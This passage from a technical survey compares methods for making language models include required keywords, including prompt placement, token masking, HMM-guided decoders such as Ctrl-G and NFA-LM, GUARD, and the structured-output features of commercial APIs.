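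Where the rules were placed mattered about as much. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message raised the per-rule rate by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer would have to test the particular model to know which placement works better.

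With 40 rules written as continuous prose, Gemini 3.5 Flash's per-rule rate was 18.1 points lower than with plain text, while the other models' rates differed by less than a point. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules.

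## Decoding guided by the chance of completing the list

If a prompt isn't reliable enough, a decoder can enforce the keywords. NeuroLogic searches for one highly probable text that contains them. Several more ambitious methods, published since 2023, try to sample texts that contain all the keywords while preserving the model's relative probabilities for those texts.

### The conditional distribution as a target

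The target of these methods is the conditional distribution, which rejection sampling produces if it has enough time. If p(y) is the model's probability for a text y and C is the constraint,

$$p(y \mid C) = \begin{cases} p(y)/Z & \text{if } y \text{ satisfies } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Z is the total probability of all texts that satisfy C, which is the chance that a text sampled from the model without constraints satisfies C.

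Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, give two reasons to treat this as the ideal. First, dividing by the same Z leaves the relative odds of any two compliant texts unchanged. If a model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, it still is after conditioning, provided both sentences satisfy the constraint. Second, of all the distributions that never break the constraint, this one is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

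Even the ideal is limited by the quality of the model, though. If a model hardly ever writes "javelin" except in lists of Olympic events, conditioning on "javelin" will mostly produce such lists.

### The rule for the next token

A decoder needs the conditional distribution one token at a time. Let x be the text so far and v a possible next token. The probability that v comes next and the finished text satisfies C can be written in two ways:

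$$p(v \mid x)\, p(C \mid x, v) = p(C \mid x)\, p(v \mid x, C)$$

Dividing by p(C | x) gives the rule:

$$p(v \mid x, C) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, p(C \mid x, v)}{p(C \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every v, so it only rescales the results. Each token's weight is therefore its ordinary probability times the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if that token comes next.

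Suppose a model writes two-word cooking instructions and has to use "garlic". It starts with "Stir" 80% of the time and "Peel" 20% of the time, and "garlic" is much more likely after "Peel". (The numbers are invented.)

| First word | Probability | Chance that "garlic" follows | Product | Share in the conditional distribution | Share under token masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 25% | 80% |
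| Peel | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 75% | 20% |

Token masking allows both "Peel" and "Stir" at the first step, because "garlic" can still follow either. At the second step it allows only "garlic". Every text therefore complies, but the proportions are wrong. The model assigns "Peel garlic" three times the probability of "Stir garlic", while masking produces "Peel garlic" only a quarter as often as "Stir garlic".

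*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens even when the model gives every string the same probability. In its example, the model generates three random binary digits, exactly one of which has to be a 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each appear a third of the time, but under masking 100 appears half the time and the other two a quarter each. This is because masking leaves 0 and 1 equally likely as the first digit, although two of the valid strings start with 0 and only one starts with 1.

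In longer texts, the keyword can be tacked on to an unrelated passage. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) required a sentence to end with "in the park". A masking tool produced a garbled passage about a silhouette and something "heavily secured", then added the phrase. Their method, Ctrl-G, estimates the second factor in the rule and produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

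### Why a large model can't supply the second factor

Calculating p(C | x, v) exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all continuations that satisfy the constraint. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 30 tokens left to write, there are about $10^{141}$ continuations. A large model's probability for each token can depend on all the text before it, so there is no general way to group continuations. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) adds that for such models, these probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate.

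Kim and colleagues prove a related result, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. They imagine a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that the solution must be correct. A program can check a solution quickly, but deciding whether a puzzle has a solution at all is hard. A model that followed the conditional distribution token by token would write only solvable puzzles, so one could use its probabilities to tell whether any given puzzle had a solution. So no efficient model can match the conditional distribution in every case. The theorem concerns a constructed worst case and doesn't rule out an efficient solution for keywords, but Kim and colleagues know of none.

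They also point out that fine-tuning can't guarantee compliance, because it changes the probabilities of tokens but never makes any of them exactly zero. A text that breaks the rule therefore remains possible.

One workaround is to train a second neural network to estimate the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues report that two such methods, FUDGE and NADO, included all the keywords in 47.0% and 88.8% of CommonGen sentences. The estimates can be wrong, and the networks need new training for new kinds of constraint.

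### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Ctrl-G and its predecessor GeLaTo, the method that *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* proposed in 2023, calculate the chance of success with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state at random and writes a token at random, with probabilities that depend only on the state. For hidden states z and tokens x, the probability of a whole sequence is

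$$p(x_{1:n}, z_{1:n}) = p(z_1)\, p(x_1 \mid z_1) \prod_{t=2}^{n} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1})\, p(x_t \mid z_t)$$

An HMM writes much worse text than a large language model, but it makes the calculation feasible because, once its current state is known, the earlier text has no further influence on what comes next. Ctrl-G uses the HMM in four steps.

1. **Distil the HMM.** The language model writes millions of texts, and training adjusts the HMM to give those texts a high probability. This happens once for each language model, without any keywords.
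2. **Write the constraint as a finite automaton.** This is a simple machine that reads the text one token at a time and keeps track of its progress. For the three tokens of "frisbee", it needs four states: nothing yet, "fr", "fris" and done.
3. **Work backwards.** For each combination of hidden state, automaton state and number of tokens left, a program calculates the chance that the automaton will finish in an accepting state.
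4. **Reweight.** At each step of writing, the program multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the HMM's chance of success after that token.

The third step replaces the impossible sum with a table. Suppose an HMM has only two states, one for cooking and one for everything else. It emits "garlic" with probability 0.1 in the cooking state and 0.01 in the other state. It stays in the cooking state with probability 0.8 and in the other state with probability 0.9. The table below gives the chance that "garlic" still appears.

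| Tokens left | From the cooking state | From the other state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 7.1% |

With two tokens left, starting from the cooking state, the calculation is

$$0.8\,(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.082) + 0.2\,(0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.019) \approx 0.145$$

Each bracket adds the chance of writing "garlic" now to the chance of writing it at the last step instead. The figures 0.082 and 0.019 come from the row above. Each row needs only the previous one, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text, not exponentially. In general, if r tokens are left, z is the hidden state, s is the automaton's state and δ(s, v) is the automaton's state after reading v,

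$$\beta_r(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{v} p(v \mid z')\, \beta_{r-1}\big(z', \delta(s, v)\big)$$

with $\beta_0 = 1$ if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. A word like "Peel" makes the cooking state more likely, and so raises the estimated chance of "garlic".

GeLaTo works on the same principle but has a special algorithm for keywords. Ctrl-G accepts any constraint that an automaton can represent. Separate automata for required words, forbidden words and length can be merged into one that accepts only texts that meet all three constraints.

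### Why the number of states doubles with each keyword

If the keywords can appear in any order, the automaton has to track which ones have appeared. For "dog" and "frisbee", it needs four states: neither, only "dog", only "frisbee" and both. Each extra keyword doubles the number, so m keywords need $2^m$ states, plus more for partly written words.

Any automaton that checks whether a text contains all $m$ keywords needs at least $2^m$ states. Suppose two texts contain different sets of keywords, so that one has "dog" and the other doesn't. If we add every keyword except "dog" to both, the first text is complete and the second is not, so the automaton must have been in different states before the addition. The same is true of any two different sets of keywords, and there are $2^m$ such sets.

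Five keywords give 32 possible sets of words already used, twenty give 1,048,576, and the 500 words of an IFScale list give about $10^{150}$, which makes this calculation infeasible for a list that long. Counting keyword occurrences isn't a substitute, because a second "dog" would raise the count without supplying "frisbee". If the keywords must come in a fixed order, however, the automaton only has to track how many have appeared in sequence, and m + 1 states are enough for m one-token words. A user could also divide a long list among the sentences of a text, five words to each, but would then be deciding which words go together.

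### What the HMM guarantees

The guarantee that every keyword appears is exact. If a token would make the constraint impossible to meet in the space left, the HMM assigns it zero chance of success, so its weight is zero. If the chance is above zero, at least one next token keeps it above zero, so the text can't reach a dead end. The guarantee holds however poorly the HMM imitates the language model, as long as the HMM gives some probability to at least one text that complies.

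The guarantee applies to the rule as the automaton represents it. GeLaTo requires a space, a comma or the end of the text after each keyword, so "eggplant" can't count as "egg". Gemma-2B can write "amazing" as a single token or as "ama" and "zing". An automaton that recognises only one of these tokenisations still guarantees that the word appears, but it may make the model write the word again.

The method calculates the chance of success exactly for the HMM, but the language model's own chance may be different, so the resulting texts follow the conditional distribution only approximately. Sun and Meel (2026) acknowledge in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* that even their guarantees on the accuracy of such calculations don't bound the difference between the HMM's chance and the language model's.

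HMMs also retain little information about the preceding text. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example "they fired the coach after just one". The next word could well be "season" or "game", but their HMM made almost the same predictions when they changed "coach" to "employee". An HMM's hidden state holds all its information about the text so far, and they prove that the amount is at most the logarithm of the number of states. This limit is 12 bits for GeLaTo's 4,096 states and 15 bits for Ctrl-G's 32,768, so having eight times as many states raises it by only three bits.

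Their remedy is to use the language model to process the text and the HMM only to look ahead. A small added layer predicts the HMM's current state from the language model's internal activations, while the backward table stays the same for every text.

### Results on CommonGen

All the methods in the next table use GPT-2 Large. "Trained on lists" means the model was fine-tuned on keyword lists paired with sentences. The other models were fine-tuned only on the sentences.

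| Method | Trained on lists | All-keywords rate (%) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | Yes | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| NeuroLogic with lookahead | Yes | 97.9 | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | No | 100 | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | No | 100 | 31.5 |
| Yidou-Weng and colleagues' method | No | 100 | 32.1 |
| GeLaTo | Yes | 100 | 34.1 |

The method guarantees the 100%, so the text quality is the more informative result. GeLaTo's best score came from a model trained on lists, a result that Zhang and colleagues leave out when they compare Ctrl-G with earlier methods. Yidou-Weng and colleagues compare their method with a standard HMM whose scores match GeLaTo's 29.0. Their method leads Ctrl-G, which uses a larger standard HMM, by only 0.6 points.

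A model trained on lists needs a different formula. It already favours the listed words, while the HMM's estimate assumes a model that has never seen the list. Multiplying the two would exaggerate the need to hurry the keywords in. GeLaTo instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the language model's next-token probabilities and the HMM's own, conditioned on the constraint:

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{HMM}}(v \mid x, C)^{0.3}\; p_{\text{LM}}(v \mid x)^{0.7}$$

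A token with zero probability under the HMM still gets zero, so the guarantee still holds. A chat model with the list in its prompt would presumably need a similar adjustment.

The quality of the HMM matters. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, BLEU-4 rose steadily as training made the HMM better at predicting GPT-2's text. Crowd workers gave GeLaTo's sentences an average overall rating of 2.60, compared with 2.28 for sentences from the same fine-tuned model with ordinary decoding. Both scored 2.52 for plausibility, so the improvement came largely from including the keywords rather than from describing more sensible scenes.

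With the smaller of two beam sizes and no training on keyword lists, GeLaTo took 14 to 39 seconds per sentence, while NeuroLogic with lookahead took about eight to ten minutes.

CommonGen scores are weak evidence of how close these methods come to the conditional distribution. On this benchmark, both GeLaTo and Ctrl-G used beam search and then picked the sentence with the highest probability under the language model. This is a sensible way to get one good sentence, but it doesn't sample from the distribution. Kim and colleagues also observe that this line of work measures success on tasks rather than distance from the ideal distribution.

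### A 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues also tested Ctrl-G on a larger model and a more practical task, suggesting text for a story. They took 800 passages from CoAuthor, a collection of stories that people wrote with GPT-3.5, and had the model either continue a passage or fill a gap in the middle. They used eight settings of 100 passages each, which differed in the task, whether one to three phrases were required, and whether there was a word limit, such as 10 to 20 words.

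The base model was TULU2-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. The researchers fine-tuned it to continue stories, had it write 5 million samples, and used them to train an HMM with about 2 billion parameters. The prompt didn't include the required phrases, so only the HMM steered the model towards them. When the model had to fill a gap, the prompt also left out the text after the gap, which Ctrl-G treated as one more required phrase that had to come at the end.

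GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the constraints in their prompts. Three crowd workers rated each suggestion from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints. In the table, a suggestion is "usable" if it meets the constraints and has a rating above 3.

| Task and constraints | Constraints met: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ctrl-G | Quality: GPT-4 | Ctrl-G | Usable: GPT-4 | Ctrl-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, phrases | 36% | 56% | 100% | 4.44 | 3.98 | 56% | 89% |
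| Continue, length | 62% | 55% | 100% | 4.44 | 4.27 | 55% | 97% |
| Continue, both | 31% | 59% | 100% | 4.26 | 3.96 | 57% | 90% |
| Fill gap, phrases | 22% | 60% | 100% | 3.33 | 3.56 | 41% | 76% |
| Fill gap, length | 54% | 20% | 100% | 3.53 | 3.73 | 17% | 78% |
| Fill gap, both | 10% | 27% | 100% | 3.10 | 3.59 | 14% | 82% |

When TULU2-7B was given the two constraints in its prompt but ran without Ctrl-G, it met both in only 1% of continuations and 3% of gaps. Enforcing the constraints with Ctrl-G made the model far more useful, but GPT-4 still wrote better continuations. In gaps, Ctrl-G's text was slightly better than GPT-4's, probably because Ctrl-G could guide its output toward the text that followed. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.449, where 1 is perfect agreement.

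The comparison was unfavourable to GPT-4 in one important way. Each model wrote 128 suggestions per passage, and the researchers kept the most probable one, although a program could have searched for one that met the constraints. If GPT-4 complied 27% of the time in independent attempts, at least one of 128 would almost certainly pass. Attempts on the same passage aren't independent, and GPT-4 may have failed every time on some passages, but this check would surely have closed much of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that Ctrl-G beats prompting alone, but it didn't test Ctrl-G against prompting with a check.

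GPT-4's 56% with one to three phrases also looks low compared with its success with four or more keywords on CommonGen. The prompt asked it to "incorporate the given keywords" and didn't say that the exact wording mattered, so GPT-4 may have changed the form of some phrases, which CommonGen allows. Each setting had only 100 passages, so chance also affects the results and could explain why GPT-4 did better on continuations with both constraints than with either one alone.

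Zhang and colleagues also applied keyword constraints to school maths problems, using the numbers given in each problem as keywords. TULU2-7B had left out at least one of these numbers in 293 of 1,319 problems. When Ctrl-G made it include them all in its working, its accuracy on those 293 problems rose by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3%, or about ten more correct answers. Most answers were still wrong, since the model could include a number without using it correctly.

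### Training the model, then rejecting failures

Kim and colleagues return to rejection sampling, which is exact but can take very long. They had Gemma-2B write 30 tokens without a prompt and required the text to contain "amazing". Only 0.23% of the texts did, so a success took 435 attempts on average.

Their method, GUARD, first trains the model to produce more texts that pass and then applies the same filter. Let g be the conditional distribution of the original model, a′ the trained model and g′ the output after filtering. Then

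$$\text{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \text{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \ln(\text{acceptance rate of } a')$$

The left side is the trained model's distance from the ideal. It is the sum of the distortion that remains after filtering and a term that grows as more texts fail. Neither term can be negative, so bringing the trained model closer to the ideal limits both the distortion and the number of attempts.

Fine-tuning on texts that pass is inefficient when so few do. Sampling 800,000 texts yields only about 1,800 examples. GUARD collects new samples from the model as it improves, and gives each passing text more weight if the current model produces it too rarely. To avoid a slow start, it takes the first 10,000 samples from the original model, prompted to include the word.

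The acceptance rate rose from 0.23% to 41.6%, so each accepted text took about 2.4 attempts on average. The divergence from the ideal was still 0.633. Kim and colleagues also tested a crude decoder that adds "amazing" as the last token if it hasn't appeared by then. Its divergence was 6.06, almost the same as the original model's with no enforcement (−ln 0.0023 ≈ 6.07), because over 99% of its texts are ordinary ones with "amazing" added at the end.

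Prompting followed by filtering also distorted the output. The texts tended to be vague and to use "amazing" near the beginning, and they were more alike. They scored 0.193 on a measure of shared four-word sequences, where lower means more varied, compared with 0.057 for the ideal and 0.067 for GUARD. A user who wants one good text may not care, but someone generating thousands of example sentences for a dictionary probably would. The main results come from a small model and one word, so they are weak evidence about how prompts affect a current chat model.

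GUARD works with any rule that a program can check. In another test, it raised the share of stories with a happy ending from 0.5% to 30.6%. But GUARD must retrain the model for each constraint, whereas an HMM needs no new training when the keywords change. This makes GUARD impractical if every user brings a different list.

### Correcting a biased decoder with several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo methods are also designed to sample from the conditional distribution. They generate several drafts in parallel, weight each draft to correct for the decoder's bias, and occasionally replace low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones.

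In the garlic example, masking turns 100 drafts into about 80 of "Stir garlic" and 20 of "Peel garlic". The weight of each is the model's probability divided by the decoder's:

$$\text{Stir garlic: } \frac{0.04}{0.8} = 0.05 \qquad \text{Peel garlic: } \frac{0.12}{0.2} = 0.6$$

The total weights are 80 × 0.05 = 4 and 20 × 0.6 = 12, which gives the correct shares of 25% and 75%. With only four drafts, however, there is a 41% chance that none starts with "Peel", and reweighting cannot add a draft that was never sampled. A decoder that already makes "Peel" more likely needs fewer drafts.

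Dang and colleagues improve the decoder in two ways. First, they use a mask that accounts for the length limit, so that a text can't reach the limit before it meets the constraints. They believe that none of the widely used tools, including the one behind OpenAI's structured output, guarantees this. Second, they add an HMM, as in Ctrl-G, so that decoding also takes into account how likely the text is to meet the constraints.

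On CommonGen with GPT-2 Large, the version with an HMM scored clearly higher in BLEU-4 than ordinary masking. The other experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and didn't involve keywords. In one, the model had to write function calls in a fixed format, with at most 128 tokens. Ordinary masking produced a valid call 95.4% of the time with 16 drafts, and both new decoders did so every time. The share of correct calls rose less, from 69.7% with ordinary masking to 71.6% with the HMM. Compared with unconstrained writing, the new mask slowed the model by 10%, while the HMM made it 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the HMM's size.

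For database queries, the HMM hardly improved on the new mask. With eight drafts, 69.1% of the queries gave the right result with the HMM, 69.0% with the new mask alone, and 67.2% with ordinary masking. A mask can guide a query throughout because the query has to follow strict rules from its first token. But with a list of keywords, even a mask that accounts for the length limit does nothing until there is barely enough room left for the missing words, and then it forces them in one after another.

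## Harder keyword patterns and what enforcement costs

When keywords may appear in any order, each additional keyword doubles the size of Ctrl-G's automaton. Sun and Meel study ten other kinds of keyword pattern, most of which cause similar growth as the number of keywords increases. They propose a decoder, NFA-LM, that handles these patterns, and compare it with Ctrl-G, token masking and prompting alone.

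### One state at a time or several

In one of the ten families, at least one word from a list has to occur on both sides of a separator, such as the word "and". In another, the token at a given position from the end of the text has to be on the list.

Ctrl-G uses a deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one state after reading any text. For the first pattern, that state has to record every listed word that appeared before the separator, since any of them could recur. Twenty words again require more than a million states. For the second pattern, where the text will end isn't known in advance, so if the pattern concerns the tenth token from the end, the state has to record which of the last ten tokens were on the list. That gives 1,024 combinations.

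A nondeterministic automaton can be in several states at once, and it accepts a text if any of its paths ends in an accepting state. For the first pattern, it follows a separate path for each word. The path for "dog" needs one state for "dog has appeared, but no separator yet" and another for "the separator has appeared, but dog has not occurred again". Twenty words need only 42 states, including a start and an end state. For the second pattern, a new path starts at every listed word and counts the tokens after it, so checking the tenth position from the end takes about 11 states.

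NFA-LM doesn't help with plain keyword lists like IFScale's, because even a nondeterministic automaton needs at least $2^m$ states for a list of m words. The argument is much the same as for Ctrl-G's automaton.

### How NFA-LM estimates the chance of completion

Like Ctrl-G, NFA-LM multiplies each token's probability by an HMM's chance of completing the pattern. Ctrl-G computes that chance by adding up probabilities, but with a nondeterministic automaton the sum can count the same text more than once. Suppose "dog" has a 10% chance of occurring on both sides of the separator, "ball" has an 8% chance, and both words do so 3% of the time. Adding the two chances gives 18%, but the chance that at least one of the words does so is 15%. No efficient exact method is known for the general problem, so NFA-LM estimates the chance from samples.

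1. **Work backwards.** For each combination of automaton state, hidden state and number of tokens left, the program collects random endings that complete the pattern. It builds them by adding a token to the front of shorter endings that it has already sampled.
2. **Remove duplicates.** If several paths produce the same ending, the program keeps only the copy from the first path in a fixed order.
3. **Estimate the total.** The program includes each ending with a probability of p times the HMM's probability for that ending. If W is the chance of completion, a sample S contains pW endings on average, so

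$$W \approx \frac{\text{average size of } S}{p}$$

With p = 5 and an average of 0.75 endings per sample, the estimate is 15%.

Sun and Meel prove that the estimates are close to the HMM's exact values with high probability, and that the running time grows only polynomially. Their experiments allowed an error of 10%. For Gemma-4-E2B, one of the models they tested, they could calculate the exact values for 232 of 500 items, and the largest error was about 0.3%.

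Their guarantee for whole texts is much weaker. The distance between the distribution of generated texts and the one that exact HMM values would produce is at most the text's length in tokens times the permitted error. For 64 tokens and a 10% error, that limit is 6.4. This distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit at these settings, and the measured errors are better evidence.

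The HMMs were also small, with 128 hidden states compared with 32,768 in the original Ctrl-G. NFA-LM's worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of hidden states, so an HMM of Ctrl-G's size would make that time more than 65,000 times longer.

### The 500-item comparison

The researchers drew 500 items from the ten families, using CommonGen keywords and merging lists to get up to 20 words. Each text could have at most 64 tokens, and each method had 256 seconds per item. They tested two small open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which also graded the texts from 1 to 4. They used XGrammar, a popular tool, for token masking.

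| Method | Model | Pattern met (%) | Seconds | Quality of successful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.2 | 1.9 | 2.93 |
| Prompting alone | Qwen3.5-2B | 38.0 | 1.0 | 1.89 |
| Prompting alone | Gemma-4-E2B | 45.4 | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | Qwen3.5-2B | 100 | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| XGrammar | Gemma-4-E2B | 100 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2 | 152.6 | 2.58 |
| Ctrl-G | Gemma-4-E2B | 43.4 | 155.6 | 2.71 |
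| NFA-LM | Qwen3.5-2B | 100 | 27.7 | 2.44 |
| NFA-LM | Gemma-4-E2B | 100 | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed mostly on patterns with large automata, where it ran out of time or memory. Its average time largely reflects the time limit. If every failure counted as 256 seconds, its successes took about 25 to 27 seconds, about as long as NFA-LM's did.

XGrammar was about ten times as fast as NFA-LM and just as reliable, but its texts were much worse. In one item, a listed word had to appear on both sides of "and", and the list included "hair", "iron", "curl", "actress" and "uses". With XGrammar, the model wrote "The actress uses an iron to curl her hair for a dramatic effect." It then repeated "end" 46 times and finished with "and uses" just before the length limit. This text satisfies the constraint but received a grade of 1.5. With NFA-LM, the sentence instead ended "for her role and uses the style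 in the film", and the text received a 3.0.

The repetition is to be expected, because the mask kept the model from stopping after its first sentence but didn't steer it towards "and uses".

### Weak points of the comparison

Sun and Meel chose the patterns because they are hard for deterministic automata, so Ctrl-G's low success rate is expected. The same patterns may still be easy for a writer to satisfy. Two of the families require some listed word to occur exactly once, or an odd number of times, and almost any sentence that uses one of the words meets that requirement. Adding words to the list makes the deterministic automaton larger but gives the writer more ways to satisfy the pattern.

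The prompt asked for every keyword, but none of the ten families requires them all to appear. The success rate measures only whether the output matches the pattern, and the judge graded only fluency and coherence. A fluent, coherent sentence with one keyword out of twenty could therefore count as a success and get full marks, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary keyword coverage.

The prompts also differed. With prompting alone, the models received the pattern as a raw regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns that is hard to read when it covers many words. A plain request such as "use one of these words both before and after 'and'" might have worked better. The notation may also have harmed the writing, since Qwen's successful texts scored lower with prompting alone than with NFA-LM. The prompt for the three decoders didn't mention the pattern at all. XGrammar might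 have done much better if the prompt had said that a second "uses" was required.

Prompting alone got a single attempt, although a program can check a pattern almost instantly. At a success rate of 61.2%, three independent attempts would succeed at least once in

$$1 - 0.388^3 \approx 94\%$$

of cases, in about six seconds. The real gain would be smaller because attempts at the same item tend to fail together, as Vasileva found with mixed rules. Even so, a comparison of methods that take 2 and 28 seconds should have included retries.

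The quality scores are hardest to compare, because each average covers only the texts that met the pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna's 2.93 is an average over 306 items, which it graded itself, while NFA-LM's scores cover all 500. Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's slight lead over NFA-LM to Ctrl-G's exact calculations. Since NFA-LM's measured errors were below 1%, a likelier reason is that Ctrl-G's average leaves out the large patterns on which it failed. NFA-LM's lead over XGrammar is more convincing, because both completed every item with the same models and prompts.

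### What a fixed format costs

Most research on the cost of enforcement concerns formats such as JSON, a standard layout for data, instead of keywords. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure how far a mask pushes a model from its own probabilities. If the permitted tokens have a combined probability of α at some step, the mask adds

$$\ln \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

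to the KL divergence between the masked and original distributions. They call the total over all steps the projection tax. A model that would normally start with "The answer is" may give the opening brace of a JSON record a probability of only 1%, so forcing the brace costs 4.6. At 90%, it would cost 0.1. With keywords, the cost comes later, when the model would otherwise end the text.

Their remedy is to have the model write a draft with no constraint, then write the final version under the mask with the draft in context. The draft makes the required tokens more probable. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on 500 competition maths problems.

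| Model | Plain prompt | Format in the prompt | Format enforced | Draft, then enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the mask causes most of the loss, but the first two columns include correct answers in any format. When the format also had to be valid, prompting alone scored 40.4% with the 7B model and 47.0% with the 14B model, slightly below the mask. Masking therefore didn't reduce accuracy here for users who need valid formatting. It lowered the 14B model's score by about five points on easier, primary-school problems, where prompting reached 91.1%.

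Drafting first beat masking alone for every model and test, but the second step turned some correct drafts into wrong final answers. In the four models with reported figures, between 73% and 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer. The second step almost never corrected a wrong draft.

Adding a draft took little extra time compared with adding the mask. With the 7B model, all 500 problems took 0.15 minutes without constraints, 1.57 with the mask, and 1.78 with a draft and the mask.

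The same idea could work for keywords. An ordinary response to a prompt could serve as the draft, and a constrained decoder could then rewrite it to include any missing keywords. But Reddy and colleagues didn't test keyword lists, and all their models had 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### Constraints that are too narrow

A mask can do more damage if it blocks text the user would have accepted. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a mask that checks TypeScript programs as a model writes them. The mask rejects some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it.

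In one task, a model tried to call a function named "isPalindrome" that it defined further down. The mask blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as "isNaN", an existing function that does something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other attempts, the model repeated itself until it reached the time or token limit.

Ordinary decoding produced significantly more working programs than decoding with a mask in 22 of 24 comparisons. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the mask and 72.3% with it.

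The researchers then tried TOML, a simple format for configuration files, with a mask that allows everything in the format's grammar. The share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for the small Gemma-2-2B and stayed at 62.5% for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already made few syntax errors. When they also banned the optional space before an equals sign, the Qwen model's share fell to 1.9% because nearly every attempt hit a limit.

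A keyword constraint can be too narrow in the same way. If a decoder accepts only "catch", it must still add that word to a sentence that already contains "catches". Listing the permitted forms, as NeuroLogic does, avoids this unless the user needs one exact form.

### What commercial services enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to offer a setting that simply requires a word in an ordinary reply. OpenAI's token bias is mainly useful for banning words. These companies mainly enforce schemas, which specify the fields of a JSON record and the kind of value each may contain. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes schemas for Claude's replies and for the inputs it sends to software tools, and Google Cloud's *Structured output* describes them for Gemini's replies.

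A developer can force a word into prose indirectly by using a regular expression. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a schema can require a text field to match one. A field called "recipe" could have the pattern `.*garlic.*`, which means any text, then "garlic", then any text. The guide's example is a username that has to start with @, so it doesn't show how well this works for prose. Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists regular expressions as unsupported, so the method isn't available on every host.

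OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a similar option for tools. A developer can supply a regular expression or a grammar (a set of rules for building valid text), and the model's input to the tool must follow it. The examples use GPT-6 Astra, so a developer could have Astra send its recipe to a tool that accepts only text containing "garlic".

If a schema can limit a field to a single value, three fields would also work: free text, a field that permits only "garlic", and more free text. OpenAI and Google both keep the fields in the schema's order, so a program can join them into one passage.

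All these methods become awkward with several keywords. The three-field method fixes their order in advance. A simple regular expression that allows any order has to list every possible order, 120 for five words and more than 3.6 million for ten. OpenAI's grammars don't support lookahead, a notation that would avoid listing them.

These features can also fail as XGrammar did with "end". OpenAI warns that a grammar can lead to "excessively long or repetitive outputs" that are valid but wrong, and advises developers to explain the grammar to the model as well as enforce it. An older feature that enforces only valid JSON can produce an "unending stream of whitespace" if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON.

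Output still needs a final check when a schema is enforced. OpenAI notes that a refusal or a response that reaches the token limit may not match the schema. Google Cloud accepts requests with unsupported schema fields but ignores those fields, so a developer may think a rule is in force when it isn't.

People who run a model themselves have more options. They can use XGrammar, whose *Structural Tag Usage* lists fixed strings, regular expressions, grammars and ways to switch between free and constrained text. They can also use Ctrl-G or NFA-LM, which need more control over token probabilities than the commercial services give their customers.
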